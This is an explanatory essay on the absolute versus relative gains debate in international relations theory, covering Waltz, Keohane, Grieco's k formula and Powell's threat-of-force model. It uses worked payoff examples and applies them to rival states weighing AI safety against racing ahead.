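# Relative and Absolute Gains in International Relations and the Acceptance of AI Risk

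## The dispute over whether states seek absolute or relative gains

The debate over absolute and relative gains in international relations is about whether states want to do well from their dealings with one another or to do better than their rivals. It took place mainly in the 1980s and early 1990s and focused on trade and military security, but the same question arises when a government sets its policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose two rival states are developing advanced AI, and one can speed up its work, for instance by dropping some safety requirements. Speeding up would put it ahead, but would also raise the chance of an accident severe enough to harm both countries, whichever caused it.

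Whether a government should speed up AI development may depend on what it counts as a gain. In an invented example, each state ends up with 10 if the government holds back. If it speeds up, it ends up with 9 and its rival with 5, with the added danger already counted in both figures. A government that looks only at its own result will hold back, since 10 is more than 9, while one that looks only at the gap will speed up, since it will then be 4 ahead instead of level. The two may choose differently even if they agree entirely about how dangerous the technology is.

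A state's absolute gain is what it gains from an outcome, whatever others gain. Its relative gain is its own gain minus a rival's. In the example, speeding up brings an absolute gain of 9 and a relative gain of 4. Teaching material from the Open University applies the distinction to China and the United States, either of which might give up some economic growth or a trade benefit because it worried that the other would improve its relative position in security.

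The distinction makes no difference when two states divide something of fixed size, such as a piece of territory, because one can gain only what the other loses. If the total is 10 and a state's share is V, its lead is 2V − 10, so anything that raises its share also widens its lead. A government that seeks absolute gains will then make the same choices as one that seeks relative gains. The political scientist Steven Miller (2025), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, holds that every good important enough to fight over is of this sort, which is one of his reasons for thinking the debate misconceived. That claim is too strong, at least for AI, because a catastrophe that harms both states shrinks the total, and avoiding it leaves both better off. In that case, the two kinds of government can prefer different policies.

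### Waltz and the insecure state

The best-known argument that states must attend to relative gains comes from Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the founding work of neorealism. Waltz began from anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements or protect them. Two states can trade peacefully for a century under anarchy in this sense. *Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer, 2009) traces the theory to two assumptions, that states act in an anarchic system and that their primary motive is to survive. From these Waltz deduced that states will care greatly about their place in the balance of power and will try to be somewhat stronger than their potential rivals.

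A state that cannot call on anyone for protection has to rely on its own strength, and how much it needs depends on how strong its possible attackers are. This gives it a reason to care about relative gains, since wealth and technology can become military power. Waltz argued that when two states consider an agreement that would benefit both, a state that feels insecure has to ask which of them will gain more. If the benefits split two to one, the state with the larger share might use its extra gains to damage or even destroy the other. A government that fears this may reject an agreement that would have made its country considerably richer.

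Neorealism is the theory that anarchy makes states put security, and so relative power, first. In a later essay, *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz described power as a possibly useful means, whereas Hans Morgenthau, an older realist, had treated it as an end in itself. Waltz argued that a state runs risks if it has too much power as well as too little, because weakness may invite an attack and great strength may frighten other states into arming against it.

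The qualification matters for the AI example. A government of the kind Waltz described speeds up because it fears what its rival could do to it with better AI. Without that fear, it would lose its reason for watching the gap, whereas a government that prized being first for its own sake would still want to race. Much of the teaching on the subject omits this distinction. Miller reports a classroom version in which realists hold that states "do and should pursue only" relative gains, which is much cruder than Waltz's argument requires.

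### Keohane and the problem of cheating

Waltz's chief opponent in this debate did not dispute the starting point. Robert Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, asked whether the rich market economies could go on cooperating once the United States no longer dominated them, and he answered on the realists' own terms. He assumed that states are rational egoists, meaning that they pursue consistent objectives and judge outcomes by their own welfare. He then tried to show that the realists' pessimism did not follow. The position that grew out of this work is neoliberal institutionalism, or neoliberalism for short: the theory that states under anarchy can still cooperate for mutual gain when institutions deter cheating. (It has nothing to do with the economic doctrine of the same name.)

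Keohane used "cooperation" to mean that governments adjust their policies to one another when those policies actually or potentially conflict. He distinguished this from harmony, in which each state's selfish policy already serves the others and nobody needs to cooperate. He agreed with Waltz, whom he cited, that harmony is rare. But he denied that governments which fail to cooperate must have incompatible interests, since they may all want the same agreement and still not get it.

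His main illustration was the prisoner's dilemma, from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A prosecutor questions two guilty partners separately. If neither confesses, each serves thirty days for a minor offence. If both confess, each serves a year. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves five years. Each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve a year when they could have served thirty days.

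Keohane ranked the results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In the table, the first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's. Cooperating might mean keeping an agreement to limit dangerous AI work, and defecting might mean secretly breaking it.

| | State B cooperates | State B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **State A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

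If B keeps the agreement, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. Either way, A does better by breaking it, and the same is true for B. Both therefore break it and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had kept it. Robert Powell (1994) points out in *Anarchy in international relations theory* that a player in a single round does not need to guess what the other will do, because breaking the agreement is always better. Reassurance alone is therefore useless here, since a government convinced of its rival's good faith would still cheat to get 4 instead of 3.

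A third party that punished cheating would help. Keohane imagined that the two prisoners belong to the Mafia, which kills informers. If a prisoner expects to die for confessing, silence becomes his best choice whatever his partner does, and the dilemma disappears. Courts give citizens who sign contracts a milder version of this protection. States under anarchy have no such protection, so the neoliberal argument needs a substitute.

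### How repetition can sustain cooperation

Keohane found the substitute in governments' repeated dealings with each other. If the same two players face the dilemma over and over, each can answer cheating in one round by refusing to cooperate in later ones. The threat of losing cooperation then partly serves the purpose of a court. How well it does so depends on how much weight a government gives to the future, and one can calculate the weight needed from the payoffs above.

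Let f be the value that a government puts on a payoff in the next round, compared with the same payoff now. If f is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 today, and a payoff of 10 in the round after that is worth 8.1. Suppose that each government cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects for good. A government that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round:

3 + 3f + 3f² + … = 3/(1 − f)

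A government that cheats gets 4 at once and then 2 in every later round, because its rival has stopped cooperating:

4 + 2f + 2f² + … = 4 + 2f/(1 − f)

Cooperation is at least as good as cheating when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − f) gives 3 ≥ 4(1 − f) + 2f, which simplifies to

f ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5

The numerator is a government's immediate gain from cheating. The denominator is the difference between the payoff from successful cheating and the payoff from the mutual defection that follows. When f is 0.8, steady cooperation is worth 15 and cheating is worth 12, so the agreement holds. When f is 0.25, cooperation is worth only 4 and cheating is worth about 4.7, so the agreement fails even though its terms have not changed.

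A milder rule than permanent punishment can also deter cheating. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, on whose work Keohane drew, studied a strategy called tit for tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against such a player, a government that cheats once and then returns to cooperation gets 4 and then 1, instead of 3 and 3. It gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so cheating brings no net gain when f is at least 0.5. This is the same threshold as for permanent punishment, though the two can differ with other payoffs. Axelrod showed that tit for tat does well in a variety of settings when players value future rewards enough, and that cooperation can emerge even among pure egoists if enough of them start out willing to cooperate.

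None of this makes cooperation certain. Two governments that both expect the other to cheat will keep defecting whatever the value of f, since neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. The threat of retaliation also works only if a government can tell when the other has cheated, and institutions can help with this. Keohane thought cooperation was most likely among a small number of states that watch one another closely and deal with one another on many issues at once, so that a reputation for cheating would hurt a state. Governments can often withdraw from an agreement once they find that a partner is breaking it, which limits what the cheater can gain. Some institutions can also exclude states that do not contribute. For example, only members of the International Energy Agency may draw on its arrangements for sharing oil in an emergency.

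The calculation assumes that the players will meet again on the same terms, a weakness that bears directly on AI. Miller objects that once one side can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because the victim of cheating cannot retaliate. The formula can capture part of this objection. Suppose that a government values the next round at 0.9 of the present one but sees only an even chance that the next round will take place in anything like the present form. Its effective f is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and it cheats. This worry rarely arises in ordinary trade disputes, but it certainly could with a technology that might let one state dominate the other or might ruin both.

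### Where the two schools part

Joseph Grieco, Keohane's main realist critic, acknowledged that neoliberals share the realist view of states as the major actors in world affairs. They also agree that states are unitary and rational, meaning that each acts like a single decision-maker pursuing consistent aims. Both schools accept that anarchy makes cooperation harder, but Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that neoliberals had misunderstood how it does so.

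The trouble comes from the word "egoist", which the two sides seem to share. For Keohane, an egoist judges an outcome by its own welfare and is indifferent to the welfare of others, so an egoist state wants absolute gains by definition. A state of Waltz's kind is just as selfish, but it cannot be indifferent to its rival's gains, because they may one day become a threat. The numbers in the table can therefore be read in two ways. If they record only what each state receives, a realist will object that they leave out something the state cares about. If they already include everything the state cares about, the derivation holds for realists too, but someone must then show that real conflicts have payoffs in this order.

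A hypothetical treaty between two states limits AI development, with inspections so good that neither side can cheat. Without the treaty, each state gets 2; with it, one gets 3 and the other gets 5. In the neoliberal view, working inspections resolve the main difficulty, since both states are better off. A neorealist would expect the first state to hesitate still, worried about what its rival might do with the extra 2. Verification can't remove this worry, because the rival would be complying with the treaty. Preventing cheating may thus leave the distribution of gains unchanged, and a government worried about distribution will want something else, such as different terms or some assurance against attack.

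Textbooks understate how often the contrast is a matter of degree. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, describes neoliberals as assuming that states focus "primarily" on absolute gains and structural realists (another name for neorealists) as assuming that states are "largely" concerned with relative ones. Keohane conceded that governments may want "positional goods" such as high status, which a state can have only by standing above others. He accepted that such governments may therefore resist a deal that helps everyone but helps another state more, though he did not build his theory on these cases.

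Baldwin's *Neorealism and Neoliberalism* (1993) collects the main articles in the exchange, including Grieco's critique and Powell's attempt to recast the problem in terms of the threat of force. In retrospect, Miller complains that the two camps were arguing about which preferences to assume rather than about observable state behavior, so no evidence could have settled the dispute. This criticism seems fair for much of the original exchange, but it is less damaging if the assumptions lead to different predictions, as they do for the treaty. A state that wants only absolute gains should sign once inspections are reliable, whereas a state that fears its partner's larger share should keep bargaining over the terms.

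## Relative gains as a preference: Grieco's formula

A state that rejects a perfectly verified treaty because its rival would get the larger share is behaving as Joseph Grieco expected states to behave. Grieco (1988) attributed five propositions to realism. States are the main actors in world politics. They act as unitary, rational agents, because the costs of doing otherwise are so high. Anarchy shapes their relations with one another and leads them to put security first, and international institutions can affect cooperation only marginally. Keohane accepted much of this but not the claim about institutions, so Grieco had to show why states would still hesitate to cooperate once an institution had stopped the cheating. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

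1. Under anarchy, nobody can be relied on to stop one state from attacking or even destroying another.
2. States want above all to survive and remain independent.
3. Whether a state survives depends on how strong it is compared with possible attackers.
4. A partner can turn its gains from cooperation into strength.
5. A partner may later become an attacker.
6. A state may therefore refuse an agreement that would benefit it if its partner would gain more, even when it is certain that the partner will not cheat.

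Grieco's 1988 article argued that neoliberals misunderstood anarchy. They took it to mean that nobody enforces agreements, but for Grieco it also meant that nobody guarantees a state's survival. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on his theory, describes this as the difference between lacking a rule-enforcer and lacking a protector. If a state lacked only an enforcer, it would have to worry about whether its partner was honest. Because it also lacks a protector, it must worry about its partner growing strong, even if that partner is honest.

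The argument depends largely on the claims that gains become strength and that partners become attackers, and neither is always true. Denmark could gain far more than Sweden from a fishing agreement without giving Sweden any reason to fear an invasion. The argument therefore supports a concern about relative gains that varies with the partner and with what is at stake, which is how Grieco treated it.

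In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco called states "defensive positionalists". They are positional because they judge a deal partly by where it will leave them relative to others. They are defensive because they are motivated by fear of falling behind, and they need not want the largest possible lead.

### The meaning of k

Grieco expressed the dispute in two formulas for a state's utility, meaning the value it places on an outcome. V is the state's own payoff and W is its partner's. For neoliberals, U = V. For realists,

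U = V − k(W − V), with k greater than 0.

The number k is the state's sensitivity to relative gains. Since V − W is the state's relative gain, its utility is its absolute gain plus k times its relative gain. When k is 1, a state will accept a loss of 1 if its rival loses more than 2. When k is 0, the formula describes Keohane's egoist. A negative k would describe goodwill. At −0.5, for example, a state values an outcome at the average of the two payoffs. One of Grieco's sources on utility functions was the political theorist Michael Taylor, who treats altruism and the wish for superiority in a single chapter of *The Possibility of Cooperation*.

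Grieco let k vary. States with a common defence will worry less about an ally's larger gain than about the same gain by an antagonist. According to Knowt, a long alliance against a common enemy lowers k, while a state's relative decline and gains that convert easily into military capabilities raise it. A history of conflict with the partner should raise it too. By this reasoning, the United States would have a higher k towards China than towards Britain, and a higher k over advanced AI than over soybeans.

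Suppose a deal would give one state 3 and its partner 6, while both get 0 without it. The first state's utility from the deal is 3 − k(6 − 3), or 3 − 3k. At k = 0.5 this is 1.5, and the state accepts. At k = 1 the deal is worth nothing to it, and at any higher k it refuses. The partner's utility is 6 + 3k, which rises with k. In general, a state offered the smaller share refuses once k exceeds V/(W − V), its own gain divided by the gap between the two gains. If the partner gained 4 instead of 6, the first state would accept at any k below 3.

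The partner may be able to reverse this kind of refusal by handing over part of its gain. An equal split of 4.5 each would remove the gap and make the deal acceptable at any k, but a smaller transfer is usually enough. At k = 2, the first state accepts once it receives more than 0.6. As an example of such side payments, Grieco cited the subsidies that helped bring Ireland and Italy into the European Monetary System, which linked European currencies.

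### The amended prisoner's dilemma

The formula also changes the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, in which a state got 4 for cheating alone, 3 when both cooperated, 2 when both cheated and 1 for cooperating alone. If k is 1 for both states, a state that cheats alone now gets 4 − (1 − 4), or 7, and its victim gets 1 − (4 − 1), or −2. The payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual cheating stay at 3 and 2, because both states get the same amount.

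| | State B cooperates | State B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **State A cooperates** | 3, 3 | −2, 7 |
| **State A defects** | 7, −2 | 2, 2 |

It is still a prisoner's dilemma, but one in which cheating pays much better. The weight f that a government must give to the next round for cooperation to last was (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or 0.5. It is now

f ≥ (7 − 3)/(7 − 2) = 0.8

For any k, the threshold is (1 + 3k)/(2 + 3k), which approaches 1 as k increases but never reaches it. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) gives the example of two states that leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could shoot down the other's in reply. If such an arrangement had the payoffs above and f were 0.7, it would last between states that cared only about absolute gains but collapse between states with a k of 1.

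Grieco's formula rewards a lead as much as it penalises a deficit, so it fits his phrase "defensive positionalists" imperfectly. The threshold rises only because the cheat's payoff goes from 4 to 7, and that increase is a reward for being ahead. A strictly defensive state would mind a deficit but take no extra satisfaction in a lead. Its payoffs at k = 1 would be 4, 3, 2 and −2, and the threshold would stay at 0.5. Such a state would, however, need more trust. Suppose that f is 0.8 and that the rival will either cooperate until cheated or cheat from the start. A state with a k of 0 does best to begin by cooperating if it sees more than a 25 percent chance that the rival is cooperative. The defensive state needs a chance of more than 57 percent, because being cheated is so much worse for it. One could defend the formula by saying that a lead is a margin of safety, but that has to be argued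 case by case.

A concern for relative gains can also create a dilemma where there was none. If two states each get 4 from mutual restraint, and a state that breaks it alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 1, neither has a reason to cheat first. With a positive k, breaking it alone is worth 3 + 2k, which exceeds 4 once k is above 0.5. Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, concluded that a concern for relative gains does impede cooperation between two states and helps to justify viewing anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. He found that this concern matters much less when the states' own payoffs do not already form that dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. The example is consistent with the first of these findings, since a small k leaves mutual restraint intact, whereas in the original dilemma any positive k makes cooperation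 harder.

Repeating the game cannot sustain an agreement whose benefits are too unequal. In the hypothetical AI treaty described earlier, one state got 3 and the other 5, against 2 each without a treaty. The first state's utility from the treaty is 3 − 2k, which falls below 2 once k exceeds 0.5. It then prefers no treaty to one that both sides keep. Knowt calls this "amended deadlock". Threatening to end cooperation cannot deter a state that would prefer it to end, however much that state cares about the future.

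Grieco drew predictions from this difference that distinguish the two theories. Neoliberals expect agreements to work better among few partners, since a small group is easier to bargain with and to police. Grieco argued that realists would see an advantage in more partners, because a state is then less likely to suffer from unequal gains. The theories also disagree about cooperation that brings gains in several areas at once, such as industrial projects with military uses. The large absolute gains should attract states as Keohane describes them, but states as Grieco describes them should hold back for fear of what a partner could do with its share. Cooperation on advanced AI is a clear example, and with only two leading countries, it offers little of the reassurance that a larger group might bring.

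### Security, bargaining power and status

Two governments may have the same k for different reasons. Grieco stressed security. In a passage that the Open University quotes, he described states as "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities" because they want to survive.

A rival's larger gain can also hurt a state that has no fear of attack. If two countries negotiate tariffs every few years, the one that gained more from the last agreement can more easily withstand the failure of the next talks, so it can hold out for better terms. Knowt mentions that a partner may convert its gains into bargaining power as well as military power. In both cases, the state cares about the gap because it affects the state's own later payoffs.

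Status is different if a government values it for its own sake. The first country to land people on the Moon won a prestige that no later country could share, whatever the landing did for its security. *Concern with Relative Position and Productive Social Cooperation* (Tyssedal, 2024) starts from the view that people care strongly about relative position and value some goods partly for the position they confer. That view is about people rather than states, but leaders and voters may well want their country to be first.

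These motives are hard to tell apart in a single decision, because a k of 2 leads to the same refusal whatever the motive. They differ in what would reduce k. A dependable guarantee against attack would lower it for a government that fears for its security, but would do little for one that expects a hard trade negotiation and nothing for one that wants to be first. Grieco thought k would rise or fall with circumstances such as alliances and the ease of turning gains into weapons. This fits the security motive well and the bargaining motive partly, but it fits the status motive badly, because an ally can outrank a state as easily as an enemy can.

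### A state that cares only about the gap

As k grows, a state's own payoff matters less relative to the gap. In the extreme case, only the gap matters, and utility is V − W. Textbook realism sometimes suggests a state like this, which has very strange preferences.

Suppose that two such states have 10 each, and that a catastrophe would leave both with 0. The gap is zero either way, so both states are indifferent between parity and mutual ruin. Now suppose that one has 8 and the other 12. The weaker state prefers ruin because it would close the gap of 4. It would still prefer ruin if both states ended at −100, since the gap would again be zero. If such a government were losing a race to build advanced AI, it would welcome an accident that destroyed both countries.

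Grieco's states put survival first and watch the gap because a stronger rival might destroy them, so it would be absurd for them to choose destruction in order to close it. His formula is consistent with this only if ruin has a low enough score. If ruin scores 0, the state that has 8 against its rival's 12 would prefer ruin once k exceeded 2, because 8 − 4k would then be negative. If ruin scores −100, k would have to exceed 27. One could also apply the formula only to outcomes that the state survives, which is closer to Grieco's reasoning, since he devised it for agreements in which both partners gain. Even a modest k may affect how much risk of a catastrophe a government accepts, but this does not make the government indifferent to the catastrophe itself.

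### Can zero-sum politics be tragic?

Realists often describe international politics as tragic, as John Mearsheimer did in the title of a 2001 book. In their view, states that mainly want to be safe end up in arms races and wars that leave all of them worse off. One objection to combining this view with a heavy emphasis on relative gains is that if politics is close to zero-sum, anarchy cannot make it tragic, because no outcome is worse for both sides.

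The objection is decisive for two states that care only about the gap. One state's utility is V − W and the other's is W − V, so the two always add up to zero, and whatever lowers one raises the other. Neither state would count a war that devastated both equally as a loss. The prisoner's dilemma also disappears, since mutual cooperation and mutual cheating both give each state a utility of zero.

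The zero-sum bargaining that Miller describes is less exposed to this objection. In his standard example, two states divide a dollar, which might stand for territory or for access to one state's market. States that want as many cents as possible can still waste some of the dollar by fighting over it. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models similar losses. In the model, states arm to deter each other, and the arms also influence how they settle their disputes. But arming makes the status quo less valuable to the state that pays for it, and this feedback raises military effort on both sides even if neither state values a lead for its own sake.

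The objection largely doesn't apply when k is moderate. If both states have the same k, their utilities add up to V + W, so they have a common interest in the total. Whether a particular disaster is bad for both depends on how evenly the losses are divided. The table shows, for a disaster in which one state loses 10, how much the other must lose for both to consider themselves worse off.

| k | Other state's loss |
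|---|---|
| 0 | any loss |
| 1 | between 5 and 20 |
| 4 | between 8 and 12.5 |
| 9 | between 9 and about 11.1 |
| only the gap matters | none |

A catastrophe that harmed two states equally would be bad for both at every finite k. Grieco also does not need a high k to explain failed cooperation. A state with a k just above 1 would refuse the deal worth 3 and 6, and at that level a wide range of disasters would still leave both states worse off. But at a k of 9, a state that lost 10 would consider itself better off if its rival lost 12, and the objection begins to apply.

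Much therefore depends on the size of k, which the formula takes as given. Powell noted that one could read the formula as a reduced form, which summarises an underlying process without describing it. He doubted that Grieco read it this way, since Grieco seemed to think that a state's utility must always include a term for relative gains. Powell denied that this holds for every model. In the exchange *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco called Powell's own model constructive but complained that it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. If k only summarises the danger of attack, a government should stop caring about the gap once its rival would lose more by attacking than it could gain, but some of the concern will remain if k also reflects bargaining power or status.

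## Relative gains as a result of the threat of force: Powell's model

In his 1991 article, Powell showed how states might worry about relative gains without valuing them. Like Keohane's egoists, the states in his model want only absolute gains. But they can use force, and a state that gains more from a deal may become strong enough to attack its partner. The partner can foresee this and reject the deal, for much the same reason that Waltz gave.

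### Preferences and constraints

Powell observed that earlier scholars had generally traced the differences between neorealism and neoliberalism to different assumptions about what states want. Miller uses a comparison from economics to explain why this is odd. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors both want as much profit as possible. The monopolist usually charges more, which economists explain by the difference in the market rather than by greater greed. Powell likewise kept states' preferences fixed and changed their constraints, meaning the features of their situation that limit what they can do or what they will get by doing it.

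Powell's 1994 review essay relies on a related distinction, between preferences over outcomes and preferences over actions. A government may prefer being rich and safe to being poor and safe (a preference over outcomes) and still refuse a profitable treaty (an action), because it expects the treaty to leave it rich but in danger. We can infer little about what it wants from its refusal until we know what it expected its rival to do next. Powell warned against drawing the distinction too sharply, since an outcome in one game may be a policy choice in a larger one. For example, a trade agreement is the outcome of a negotiation, but also one move in a longer contest in which war is possible.

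The larger game in the 1991 article connects economic dealings with war. According to a set of course notes, *Chapter 5 Institutions (Week 5)*, the states care only about absolute gains throughout the formal analysis, and relative gains matter only because the model assumes that the economically stronger state is more likely to win a war. A state that gains more from cooperation therefore improves its chances in any later fight. Whether it would fight depends on the cost of war. If that cost is low enough to make force worth using, its partner has reason to avoid cooperation that is less profitable for it than for the other state. If the cost is too high, the partner can accept any gain, even a smaller one.

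The course notes conclude that structural realism cannot account for the change in cooperation, because the international system is anarchic in both cases and a change in the cost of war does not alter it. This is a fair objection to explaining failed cooperation by anarchy alone, but it is weaker against Grieco, who let k, his measure of a state's sensitivity to relative gains, vary with circumstances. Powell held that many of the differences between the two schools appear as special cases of his model, with each school describing how the same states would act under different constraints.

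### A deal between two states

An invented example, much simpler than Powell's model, shows how the reasoning works. States A and B hold 10 each. A deal would give A 3 and B 6. The state that gained more from the deal would be certain to win a war, and the winner would take all of the original 20 but none of the other state's gains from the deal. Using force would reduce a state's total by c, whether it won or lost.

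Without the deal, the two sides are evenly matched, so each would win a war half the time. A war would then be worth 10 − c to each side on average. That is less than the 10 each side already holds, so neither attacks.

With the deal, B is the stronger state. It has 16 if it stays at peace and 26 − c if it attacks, so it attacks when c is below 10. A would then lose its original 10 and have at most 3 left, so it refuses the deal and keeps 10. If c is 10 or more, B gains nothing by attacking, so A accepts the deal and ends with 13. (This assumes that a state that does equally well either way stays at peace or accepts the deal.)

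B's gain of 6 is not part of A's payoff. A compares 3 with 10 when the cost of fighting is low and 13 with 10 when it is high, and picks the larger number. Someone who watched A's decisions without knowing about the threat could easily think that A resented B's larger share, because when c is 5, A would turn down a deal worth 3 to itself and 6 to B but accept one worth only 2 to each.

B also suffers from its own ability to attack. When c is 5, there is no deal, and B ends with 10 instead of 16. B would do better if attacking reduced its payoff more, since A would then sign. Promising not to attack would not help, because once A had signed, B could get 21 by attacking and only 16 by keeping the promise. B could, however, offer A an equal split of 4.5 each. Neither would then be stronger, and both would be better off than without a deal.

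Inspections would not solve A's problem, because B attacks with gains it received without cheating. To solve it, Keohane's institutions would have to do more than deter cheating, for instance by organising sanctions against an attacker to raise c to 10.

### Buying off the stronger state

It seems wasteful for A to give up the deal, or for B to fight a war, when the two could negotiate. Political scientists have developed much of the modern theory of war to address this puzzle. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell argues that because fighting is costly, there is always some settlement that would have left both sides better off, so one has to explain why they fail to reach it.

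In the example, B would get 20 − c of the original holdings by attacking. A can prevent the attack by letting B have that much peacefully, which leaves A with c. With its 3 from the deal, A ends up with 3 + c. A could have had 10 without the deal, so it accepts the deal only if c is at least 7.

| Cost of fighting (c) | A's result without bargaining | A's result if it can buy B off |
|---|---|---|
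| 5 | at most 3, refuses | 8, refuses |
| 7 | at most 3, refuses | 10, accepts |
| 9 | at most 3, refuses | 12, accepts |
| 10 or more | 13, accepts | 13, accepts |

When c is between 7 and 10, bargaining makes possible a deal that would otherwise fail. Below 7, A still refuses, even though nobody expects a war, because it does not want to have to make concessions later. The threat of force may therefore keep two states from trading even when they are completely at peace, so the lack of fighting would be poor evidence that they have stopped worrying about relative gains.

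A keeps as much as c only if it can make B a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose instead that a war would cost each side c and that they split the savings from avoiding it equally. War would leave A with −c out of the original 20 and B with 20 − c. Avoiding it saves 2c in total, so each side gets c more than it would from fighting, and A is left with nothing of its original 10. Accepting the deal would then leave A with 3, so A would refuse it whenever c is below 10, just as it did when bargaining was impossible.

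### How a concern for relative gains can arise

A slightly larger gain would not realistically make victory certain. Suppose instead that B starts with an even chance of winning, which rises by 10 percentage points for each unit by which its gain exceeds A's. The deal worth 3 to A and 6 to B then gives B an 80 percent chance. An attack would bring B, on average, 16 − c of the original 20. If c is below 6, this is more than the 10 B already holds, so A must give B some of its own holdings to prevent the attack. A keeps 4 + c of its original 10 and ends with 7 + c after its gain from the deal, so it accepts the deal if c is at least 3.

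The same calculation works for any deal. Let V be A's gain, W be B's larger gain, and r be the increase in B's chance of winning for each unit of the gap. By attacking, B would get on average

20 × (0.5 + r(W − V)) − c

A keeps the rest of the 20, which is 10 + c − 20r(W − V). To find out how much better off the deal leaves A, one adds V and subtracts the 10 that A would have had anyway:

V − 20r(W − V) + c

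Apart from the added c, this is Grieco's formula, V − k(W − V), with k equal to 20r, so k is 2 when r is 0.1 and 1 when r is 0.05. A wants only its own wealth, but it behaves as if it disliked B's advantage. This apparent dislike comes from what the two could fight over (the 20) and how easily gains become military strength (r).

The match holds only while B's threat is real, which requires 20r(W − V) to be greater than c. If r is 0.1 and c is 4, A can ignore any gap up to 2, because B would not gain by attacking. Beyond that, A loses 2 for each further unit of the gap. The match also fails once B is certain to win, since a larger gap cannot improve B's chances. A single value of k would therefore misdescribe A, which is indifferent to small gaps and worried about large ones.

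Powell had this kind of relation in mind when he allowed in his 1994 essay that Grieco's formula might be a reduced form. He also thought that the debate had confused effects with causes. In Miller's account of the essay, how much a state cares about relative gains depends on its security environment, including the offence-defence balance (how easy it is to attack compared with defending) and the security dilemma (in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe). One can still assume that a state cares about relative gains, but the strength of that concern then needs its own explanation, so a high k does not fully explain a state's refusal.

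If k were a fixed trait of a government, a rise in the cost of fighting would not change whether it accepts a given deal. But in the example with r at 0.1, A refuses the deal when c is 2 and accepts it when c is 4. Someone who wanted the two states to cooperate could therefore try to raise the cost of fighting or make gains harder to turn into weapons, without changing what either government wants.

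### Payments that strengthen a rival

A's calculation assumed that B would demand payment only once. With r at 0.1 and c at 4, A hands over 2 of its original 10 and gains 3 from the deal, so it ends with 11 instead of 10. But B might spend the 2 on its army. If that made B certain to win, an attack would now bring it 16 of the original 20, while it holds only 12. B could then demand another 4, which would leave A with 7. If A expects this second demand, it will refuse the deal at the start.

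Both states would be better off if B could bind itself to ask only once. A would have 11, and B would have 18 instead of the 10 it gets without a deal. Under anarchy, nobody can hold B to that promise. Powell lists this commitment problem as one of the two main reasons why bargaining fails. The other is that each side may have private information, for instance about its own strength. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) examines the case in which what one side concedes affects the next negotiation. Strategic territory is an obvious example, and access to an advanced technology may be another.

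The stronger state may also dislike an arrangement that it has to keep renegotiating. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) models two countries with competing claims to a resource, which first arm and then choose between war and settlement. Settlement avoids destruction and lets them trade, but they must negotiate future settlements under the threat of war. War prevents trade and may be destructive, but it locks in the winner's gains and removes the need to pay for arms later.

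The immediate cost of fighting can therefore be a poor guide to whether a state will attack. In the original example, where B is certain to win, a c of 12 seems high enough to deter B, which can take only 10 from A. But if victory also saved B 1 a year in military spending for five years, and B valued those years as much as the present, B would gain 15 from the war, more than the cost of fighting it. A would then have reason to refuse a deal that had seemed safe when c was 12.

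### Whether the weaker state can arm

So far A has done nothing in response to the threat, but it could spend some of its gain of 3 from the deal on its own defence. Morrow (1997), in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, argued that the case for relative gains overlooks this response. A state is still better off with trade if it can meet the threat by spending only part of its gain on the military.

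If B spends a third of its gain of 6 on arms, A can match that with 2 of its own gain of 3 and still come out 1 ahead. If B spends half, A must spend its entire gain to match it and breaks even. In general, when B spends a share s of its gain W on arms, A can match it and still profit as long as sW is less than A's gain, V. At a share of 10 percent, A still profits as long as B's gain is less than ten times its own. Morrow concluded that, unless states put a large fraction of their gains into arms, the division of benefits would have to be very unequal for either state to spend its whole gain on the military. In his view, a concern for relative gains should not block trade, even between rivals.

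This is a serious objection to the simple version of the argument, in which any gap is dangerous. It seems convincing for trade in goods such as wheat and furniture, where governments turn only a small part of the benefit into weapons. But it assumes that the weaker state can protect itself by spending about as much as its rival spends on arms. It also assumes that the rival spends only a modest part of its gain on arms, and a rival that saw a chance to take everything might spend all of it. If B spent its whole gain of 6, A would have to spend its own gain of 3 and another 3 from its original 10, which would leave it with 7. The objection is weaker still when the gain is itself a military capability, because B then has it without diverting anything from other uses.

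Other work also suggests that the terms of a trade deal matter greatly. The teaching site Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* treats the problem as a choice between spending wealth on things like schools and parks and spending it on military technology. It says that states would prefer no trade to an extremely disadvantageous agreement because of the long-run military consequences. In *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade*, Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022) modeled two countries that divide their resources among current consumption, future production and future military strength as they prepare for a possible conflict. They examined when trade's effect on the future balance of power makes it unappealing to one country. As in Powell's model, whether trade is worthwhile depends on the conditions the countries face.

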